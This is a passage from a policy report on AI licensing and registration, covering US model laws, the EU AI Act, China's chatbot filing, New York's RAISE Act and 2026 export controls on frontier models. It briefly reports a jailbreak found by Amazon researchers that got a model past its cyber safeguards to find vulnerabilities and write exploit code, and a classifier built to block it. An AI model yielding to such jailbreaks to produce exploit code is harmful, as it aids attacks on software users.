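The law leaves most of the scoring rules to the agency, including what it takes to pass. Mowshowitz, who supported the general approach, objected that a developer could spend heavily on a model without knowing whether it would earn enough points. He also feared that officials could use the reputation criterion to favour established companies or punish someone they disliked. He preferred firm safety requirements for every applicant.

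The penalties would be heavier for defying a rejection than for never applying. A developer that trained a system after the agency had rejected its application would commit a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying would be a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in prison. Mowshowitz noted that this could give a developer who expected a rejection a reason not to apply.

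#### Fast track and transfer

Some specialised systems would qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages, on the assumption that a specialised use makes a system less dangerous. Examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. The assumption does not always hold. If Tarn adapted a powerful general-purpose model to recommend films, the model might keep its other abilities. Mowshowitz therefore thought that eligibility should depend mainly on what the underlying system can do.

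Mowshowitz describes no clause on transferring permits, but he skips sections that he considers standard, which could include one. If Tarn sold its model to Orrin, Orrin would presumably need its own weights permit, because the law scores applicants on how well they restrict access to people who hold the proper permits. Orrin could also score differently from Tarn on resources and reputation. If Orrin bought Tarn's shares instead, the permit terms that Mowshowitz describes would require a new review only if the model, its users or its hardware changed substantially.

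### The 2025 model law

The Center for AI Policy published a replacement, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. According to its release (Center for AI Policy, 2025), the act exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who build narrow AI with limited applications. *Certified Safe* had estimated in 2024 that the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train and that, if trends continued, one would cost $1 billion by 2027. On those figures, the act would initially have covered few models or none if the $1 billion floor applies to the cost of a single model, but it would have covered large developers sooner if the floor applies to their total spending on training.

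The permit procedure also changed. Before a developer could deploy a frontier system, independent private auditors would have to certify that it had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and decide whether to issue a deployment permit, and it could require further safeguards first.

| | 2024 model law | 2025 model law |
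|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^24 FLOP for medium concern; dangerous or near-frontier capability for high concern | $1 billion spent on training |
| Narrow AI | Fast-track form for listed uses | Exempt if its applications are limited |
| Examination before deployment | Panel of three officials scores the application | Independent auditors certify the safeguards, and the federal office reviews the audit |
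| Data centres | Hardware permits | Minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks |
| Emergency powers | The president may suspend permits, seize weights or halt AI activity | Government intervention, with compensation for innocent parties |

The Center's release gives no reasons for these changes, but several of them address complaints about the 2024 text. The $1 billion floor and the exemption for narrow AI make it much harder to argue that the law would cover harmless systems. Audits reduce the role of the scoring system that Mowshowitz criticised, although the new office could still decide which extra safeguards to demand.

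Relying on auditors creates a different problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best current third-party assessments of AI lack important features that are standard in more established industries, and it calls for auditors to have deep, secure access to developers' confidential information. Without such access, Tarn's auditor might have to rely on whatever Tarn chose to disclose, which would make the permit only as reliable as Tarn's own account.

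The Center for AI Policy described its 2025 *Model Legislation* as "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but also as something like the minimum needed to protect humanity. It offered to help congressional offices adopt only part of the text. Soon afterward, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, publicly appealed for donations, writing that traditional donors had not funded the Center's continued work and that it would have to close within 30 days unless it raised more money. It has since shut down.

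A related bill in Congress, from December 2024, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The bill is now defunct.

### Can a licensing regime be enforced?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a June 2023 essay that licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the cost of building a model with a given level of ability, so more people could build one without a licence. The people most likely to misuse a model are also the most likely to ignore the law. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that capable models will spread, and would rather strengthen society's defences against particular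 harms.

Supporters of licensing reply that only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced models. *Certified Safe* makes this point, noting that the largest investment in training a model had risen more than a hundredfold since 2017. A regulator could supervise such a small group. Even if other developers caught up later, the delay could give society time to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues note that a model becomes less dangerous as defences improve.

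Events since 2023 have strengthened the objection for models behind the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and reported that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A training-cost floor of $1 billion would not cover such a run even in the United States. The floor would also become less effective as training costs fell. If Tarn spent $1 billion on a model and the cost of matching it halved within a year, a competitor could then build an equally capable model for $500 million without a permit.

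The cost of developing frontier models has risen. If each new generation costs more than the last, few developers can build the first model with a new and dangerous ability, and the licensing authority can identify them more easily. Licensing is therefore more practical as a check on the first such models than as a permanent barrier to everyone else. How long that check would be useful depends on how quickly others can copy the result. In the examples from Anderljung and colleagues, copying took anywhere from no time to about two years.

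### Would licensing favour large companies?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would favour incumbents. A large company can pay for lawyers, auditors and security staff, whereas a small one may give up on getting a licence. If a few companies then supplied most AI models, a flaw in one model could affect many products at once. Critics are also suspicious of large companies' involvement in the debate. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to the 2023 white paper, although the paper stresses that they did not speak for their employers.

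Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can increase incumbents' power, even when the regulator has enough expertise. They suggest subsidies and other support for smaller developers. The 2024 model law provides for fee assistance to small businesses, but fees would probably be a minor part of the cost. The law's reputation criterion could do more harm to newcomers, who have little record to show. The December 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress only stated that new requirements should not exclude new entrants.

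The $1 billion floor is a stronger answer to the concern about incumbents, because a start-up could train many models without a permit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, similarly proposed regulating companies whose total annual spending on AI research or compute exceeded a set amount, with rules focused on how those companies operate. Under either approach, incumbents would still have an advantage over a company that grows past the threshold, because it would have to win approval when its rivals may already have permits.

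### Harmless systems and open models

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the 2024 text "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career. According to a letter to the editor by Jason Green-Lowe, Chilson argued in *Reason* that the law would regulate benign systems such as weather-forecasting models and force every open-source AI project to track its users.

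Green-Lowe replied that the law explicitly exempted weather models and similar systems. Mowshowitz's account only partly supports him, because weather forecasting is on the list of uses that qualify for the fast track, but developers would still have had to submit a fast-track application. The developer of a weather model trained on less than 10^24 FLOP would initially have had no duties, so the dispute mainly concerned larger systems. The 2025 text largely resolves it by exempting narrow AI with limited applications.

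Green-Lowe answered that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. This does not answer the complaint about tracking. The criteria for a deployment permit include a plan for tracing use, and those for a weights permit include knowing customers' real identities. A developer who lets anyone download a model's weights can do neither, and also cannot shut down the copies or stop people from fine-tuning them. Mowshowitz estimated that an open model would fail five of the eight original deployment criteria and concluded that publishing the weights of a high-concern model should be illegal. The law itself bars automatic decisions about open models and requires officials to weigh their benefits as well as their risks.

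Mowshowitz and Chilson read the criteria in much the same way, although Mowshowitz approved of the result. They disagree over whether frontier models are dangerous enough to justify ending open release.

The spread of open-weight models since then has made this disagreement more important. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 38 times the 2024 law's threshold for medium concern. A weights permit could make unlicensed possession illegal, but for such a model the agency would have to enforce it against everyone who had downloaded the file. This strengthens the objection that licensing is impractical for models already in circulation. It also shows why supporters want a review before release, since a mistake is close to irreversible afterwards.

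Chilson also objected to the agency's power to make rules. When Congress rejects a federal agency's rule, the agency may not reissue one that is substantially the same. Under the 2024 text, changing a single threshold or consequence by 20% would make a rejected rule count as different. Mowshowitz conceded that this was a strong point and wanted to delete the provision. In a later comment, Green-Lowe defended the general principle that the executive should be able to update technical details as AI advances, but that principle does not require the 20% rule.

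Limits on publishing models may also face constitutional objections. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) classifies them as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs.

### Calls for licensing in 2026

In 2023 and 2024, supporters of licensing or approval regulation included leaders of major AI companies. *Certified Safe* lists Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, who told the Senate that the country needed a licensing regime. By 2026 the White House opposed the kind of institution both model laws would create. In its March framework, it asked Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework to Govern AI* (2026).

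Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a demanding federal system in August. ARI (2026) argues that frontier AI is too consequential for a laissez-faire approach and notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Under the group's plan, the government would examine each covered developer from the outset, test its models and inspect its safety practices. Private verifiers could assist, but only the government could impose binding consequences. The system would in effect require a licence if those consequences included refusing permission to train or release a model.

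The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration's actions since April 2026 together amount to a de facto licensing regime, even though the president's executive order of 2 June disclaims any authority to create a mandatory one.

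## AI registration laws in the European Union, China and New York State

The European Union (EU) has legislated for a database of AI systems with sensitive uses, and separately requires developers to report their most capable general-purpose models. China keeps lists of the chatbots and other generative AI services that companies offer to the public. New York State's registration law covers large companies that develop frontier models.

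### The European database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act treats most systems as high-risk if they serve a purpose listed in its Annex III, such as sorting job applications, grading students or deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The Act's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) applies mainly to the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The provider must register itself and the system before putting the system on the market or into service.

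Suppose Tarn, the developer in the earlier examples, sells a program that ranks job applicants. Tarn must file a public entry in the database. Under Annex VIII of the Act, the entry includes Tarn's contact details, the program's name and purpose, a short description of its data and how it works, the countries where Tarn sells it, and the instructions for use. Tarn also uploads a declaration that the program meets the Act's requirements.

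Public authorities that use high-risk systems must also register. If a city council wanted to use Tarn's program to hire staff, it would have to select the program in the database and record its own use. Under Article 26 of the Act, the council could not use the program if Tarn had not registered it. Private employers do not have to register their use, so the database would not show which companies use the program.

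Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a restricted section, which only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries omit the description of the system's data and operating logic. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, register them nationally instead.

A provider must also register a system that Annex III covers but that the provider has decided is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. As adopted in 2024, Annex VIII requires the provider to name the exemption it relies on and summarise its reasons. This gives regulators a list of companies that have exempted themselves from the stricter rules, which would otherwise be hard to compile. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in November 2025, but Article 49 still contains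 it.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027.

Registration is a legal condition for selling a high-risk system, as a licence would be. But the provider enters the data itself, and neither Article 49 nor Article 71, which governs the database, allows the Commission to reject an entry because the system is unsafe. Tarn must assess whether its program meets the Act's requirements before selling it, but for most Annex III systems the provider does this alone. Some biometric systems need a certificate from an independent body. This resembles approval regulation because the body can refuse the certificate after examining the system, while the database only records that the certificate exists.

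A provider that fails to register risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities can also order it to correct the failure and, if it does not, restrict sales of the system or have it withdrawn. They have similar powers over a registered system that turns out to be dangerous. If the system is taken off sale, the provider updates its registration entry to say so.

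### Reporting general-purpose models to the Commission

Tarn's frontier model would come under a different part of the Act. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", meaning risks that could spread widely because the model is so capable. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Tarn must send the notification within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Since developers reserve computers long before a large training run, Tarn may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished. It doesn't have to wait for an answer before it continues training or releases the model.

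Tarn may argue in its notification that its model exceeds the threshold but exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject this argument, which keeps the model in the systemic-risk category but does not prohibit it. Tarn must then follow the stricter rules, which include testing the model, reducing its risks, protecting it against theft and reporting serious incidents.

The Commission may also place a model in the category without a notification, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and it must publish a list of the models in the category. At least six months after a model is added, its provider may ask the Commission to reconsider, giving new reasons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law. It attributed the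 wider coverage of models to the EU's lower thresholds and its power to add smaller models directly.

The Commission could fine Tarn up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to notify. Since August 2026 it has also been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it normally uses this power after release, when copies of an open model may already be beyond anyone's control.

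### Filing and registration in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Officials interpret this phrase broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots. The Measures do not apply to a company that uses a model only for its own research or internal work.

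The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs two procedures. Filing (*bei'an*), the more demanding one, applies to companies that offer their own models to the public. Registration (*dengji*) is for apps that call a model already filed with the CAC.

If Tarn wanted to offer its own chatbot in China, it would first assess the model's training data and answers. A technical standard from February 2024 explains how. Tarn would have to:

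- check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable;
- prepare at least 2,000 test questions, put a random sample of at least 1,000 to the model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%;
- show that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer;
- show that it refuses no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer.

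Without the last test, a model could pass the refusal test by refusing almost everything. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

Tarn would then submit its documents to the CAC's office in its province. If the filing succeeds, the service receives a number and appears on a public list. The developer of an app that uses the filed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, can register with the local office instead, without repeating the full assessment of the model. In notices about the lists, the CAC tells companies to display the underlying model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's information page, so users can check which model they are using.

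In January 2025 the CAC reported that 302 services had been filed by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Local offices had registered another 105 apps and functions. By the end of March 2025 there were 346 filed services and 159 registered apps and functions. The CAC has accepted hundreds of services, so it is clearly not limiting the market to a few companies, but the figures do not show how many applicants failed or gave up.

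#### Does the filing work as a licence?

In China, a company that launches a public chatbot without completing the filing is breaking the rules, and officials can order it to suspend the service. If the service operates from abroad, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can have it blocked. So a company needs regulators to accept its filing before it can launch without risking suspension or blocking.

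The legal texts are less clear. An April 2023 draft of the Measures required a security assessment before a company offered a service to the public, but the final Article 17 omits the word "before". The filing procedure it refers to is, on paper, registration. It comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which allow a company to file within ten working days after its service begins. Under those rules, officials must accept a filing if the documents are complete and revoke it if the company obtained it by deception.

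China's general law on licensing also suggests that filing is not a form of licensing. The law does not let a ministry create a new type of licence through its own rules, and the Measures are rules of this kind, issued by the CAC and six other departments. Article 23 of the Measures also requires companies to obtain a licence where other laws require one, which suggests that the drafters considered filing to be different from licensing.

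In practice the CAC does more than check that the documents are complete. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that its model failed the first time, for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months. If officials can reject a service because of how it answers questions, the filing works as approval regulation, whatever its legal name. The lighter registration is closer to ordinary registration because it relies on a model officials have already accepted.

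The process can be worse for applicants because it is unofficial. A formal licensing law would normally set out the grounds for refusal, a deadline and a way to appeal. A company waiting for its filing to be accepted may have no formal refusal to challenge.

The Chinese procedure would do little about some of the dangers that worry supporters of frontier licensing. Tarn could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything under the Measures. The risks listed in the standard are mostly political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of individual rights. A model could do well on those tests and still be useful to someone planning a large cyberattack.

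### New York's RAISE Act

The registration requirement in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was added only after the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version passed that month, which had no register. That version prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, and it allowed the attorney general to ask a court to stop a violation.

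The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this text with an amended version that removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and added a duty to register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

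The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Only "large frontier developers" have to register. These are companies that have trained or started to train such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a company in California may have to register too.

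The filings go to a new state office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which is part of the Department of Financial Services. In September 2026 Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the Act, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* described him as DIGIT's first full-time hire. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November.

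#### What a developer files

State officials call the process registration, while the statute calls the document a "disclosure statement". Under section 1428, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. It must also pay a share of DIGIT's running costs. The statement must include:

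- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York;
- its significant owners;
- three contacts to receive inquiries from government bodies.

Which owners Tarn must name depends on whether its shares trade publicly. If Tarn or its ultimate parent is privately held, Tarn must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it, or did at any time in the past five years. Beneficial owners are those who enjoy the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in another name. If Tarn is publicly traded, it must name only owners of 50% or more. An investor with 40% of a listed company can often control it, especially if the other shareholders are scattered, but would not appear in the statement. By comparison, New York's Banking Law presumes that someone with 10% of a premium finance agency's voting stock controls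 it.

This list does not cover the models themselves, so Tarn would not have to state how many frontier models it has, how it trained them or what they can do. DIGIT may require further information in the statement, which could fill some of these gaps. The Act also requires DIGIT to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the details of their contacts.

Other provisions require developers to give safety information to the state and the public. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule. DIGIT currently expects these summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according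 to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The summaries can alert the state to a dangerous model that Tarn has never sold, which rules that apply only at release would not cover.

Smaller frontier developers do not register, but they must publish a shorter report with each new model and disclose critical safety incidents. The Act's main penalty clause mentions only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored these duties.

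#### Renewal and changes of ownership

A statement lasts at most two years. The developer must renew it sooner if the information in it changes materially or if ownership of the model passes to someone else. The Act sets no deadline in days for this early renewal.

If Tarn sells its frontier model to Orrin, the sale triggers a renewal, but the Act does not specify which company must file it. Tarn's statement may contain nothing about the model, so Tarn might have little to correct. Orrin may have no duty to file, because the Act defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and a company that only bought one does not clearly fit this definition. Orrin might meet the definition by fine-tuning the model, since the operations used in the original training count towards the threshold, but a court would have to decide how far that rule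 extends to a buyer.

Under the 2025 version, a buyer who acquired all of a developer's intellectual property rights in a model also took over the developer's responsibilities. The amended Act dropped that clause and kept only the reference to renewal. This looks like an oversight, because renewal on transfer serves little purpose if the new owner is not covered by the law.

If Orrin bought Tarn itself, Tarn would remain the developer and would have to update its list of owners. DIGIT would then learn who controlled the company, whereas the secretary of state might not under the state's proposed licensing bill. But the Act does not require Tarn to notify DIGIT before the sale, and DIGIT has no power to block it.

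#### Penalties for failing to register

DIGIT may impose a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information. It must first give notice and hold a hearing. A developer that does not pay its share of the office's costs can also be ordered to pay the amount owed.

A full year without filing would cost Tarn $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general's larger penalties, of up to $1 million or $3 million, apply when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The attorney general could argue that a disclosure statement is one of the required documents. If that argument failed, the daily fine might be the only direct penalty, and a large company would probably worry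 more about its reputation.

The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register. In November 2026 the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit that will lead her office's enforcement of the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

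Section 1428 bans operating without a statement, as a licensing rule might, but the Act gives DIGIT no power to refuse a complete and truthful statement, or to remove a developer from the list because its models are dangerous. DIGIT can write rules to implement the Act and may add reporting requirements, but a rule that let it reject developers on safety grounds would probably exceed that authority. The amended penalty clause omits the earlier reference to court orders, though the attorney general might still seek one under a general New York law against persistent illegality in business.

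### What registration achieves without a power to refuse

Registration gives the authority a company to contact and, in New York, the names of people there responsible for receiving its inquiries. This is most useful in an emergency. If several companies' models were involved in a cyberattack, DIGIT would already know whom to call and who owned each company. Registration also makes evasion easier to punish, because it is easier to prove that a company did not file than that a model was unsafe.

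A register can also influence buyers. A European public authority may not use a high-risk system that its provider has not registered, so a provider that wants government customers has a commercial reason to register. New York's Act has no equivalent rule, so a hospital there could keep using Tarn's model even if Tarn never filed a statement.

New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If someone stole Tarn's weights and had not yet used them to hurt anyone, Tarn would probably have no duty to tell DIGIT. The 2025 version would have covered a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Early warning is one of the main benefits of a register, and the amended definition removes much of that benefit for weight theft, the kind of incident that is hardest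 to reverse.

The authority also needs a way to check what companies tell it. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists, to test advanced models independently. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The centre could therefore test a model Tarn had released but not one Tarn used internally, although Tarn would have to send DIGIT its own summaries of the risks.

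Even accurate information may not let the authority prevent harm. Suppose Tarn registers, publishes an honest report that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and releases the model anyway. The European Commission could order Tarn to restrict or withdraw the model. In New York, Tarn would have complied with the RAISE Act as long as its own framework permitted the release.

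## The United States' reviews of frontier models before release in 2026

The federal government began to control frontier developers' releases in 2026, although Congress had passed no licensing or registration law for them. In June the Commerce Department used export law to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models, and the company responded by withdrawing them worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Meanwhile, officials were designing a review scheme they described as voluntary.

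On 5 May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). The department already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But in April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws, and the White House wanted a more formal arrangement.

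### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model".

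The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, Tarn, the developer in the earlier examples, could ask whether a model it was building was covered. It could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

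Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves departments' powers under other laws. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so Tarn could not sue officials merely for breaching section 3(c).

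The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. The order contains no penalty for declining.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch.

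At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its central instruction, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

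Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

In his letter, Lutnick gave the general reason that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details.

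Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. With it, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. That evidence comes from the company the order restricted, but the government has not published a competing assessment.

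The administration objected partly to Anthropic's conduct. Officials said the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The technology website AllThings.How (2026) reported, without naming a source, that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the release.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. He told members that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Yet Anthropic claims that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after it improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought that even a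 small remaining risk was too great. The government has not published a standard for how much risk is acceptable.

### How an export licence applies to a model

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Most controls work through a public list of more than 3,000 items, but others depend on who will receive an item or how they will use it. If Tarn wanted to sell an advanced chip to a buyer in China, it would look up the chip, find that it needed a licence, and apply to BIS. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications.

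Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, known as a deemed export. Suppose one of Tarn's engineers in New York is a Canadian citizen without permanent residence in the United States. If Tarn gives her controlled technology, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada, so Tarn may need a licence for her to do her job. This is why Lutnick's letter affected foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff as well as its customers abroad.

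BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for certain transactions, without changing the public list, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to companies exporting semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issues a public rule. The letters are private, and a competitor with a similar product may not receive one. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licence applications.

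Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person.

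Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House also raised a procedural objection. They wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

#### Is using a model an export?

A harder legal question is whether Tarn exports anything when a customer in Toronto uses its model. She receives an answer, but the weights stay on Tarn's servers. The case for calling it an export would be much stronger if Tarn sent her the weights, because she would then have the technology itself.

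In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one way the department might defend its letter, which is to argue that access to a model might give away much of what its weights contain. A foreign company could send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds this argument unconvincing because BIS has taken the position that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it.

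The essay also compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the converted form that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes do this, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction does not trigger the rule, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't either.

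Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, offers another theory, that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item, such as instructions for building a restricted weapon component. This theory fits the June letter less well, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such items.

Tarn would therefore probably need to obey a letter covering a foreign engineer's access to the weights. It would have a serious argument against a letter covering customers who only typed questions, but would face criminal penalties if it was wrong.

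The regulations generally do not cover software that is available to the public without limits on further distribution, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum. This can exclude open models, so an export letter is most useful against a closed model, which its owner can switch off.

### How the department lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios obtained. Under it, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

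Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens a model's requests and answers. The company reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

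At the same time, the company announced a commitment to give the government early access to new models, and their safeguards, when the models advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had already mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". It is unclear whether he would have lifted the controls without these promises.

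### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came under review while Anthropic's models were still restricted. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the government had requested the limited preview and that the company had told the government who was taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information, described a stricter arrangement in which the administration would approve customers case by case. The difference is important because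 only the stricter arrangement would let the government exclude a customer.

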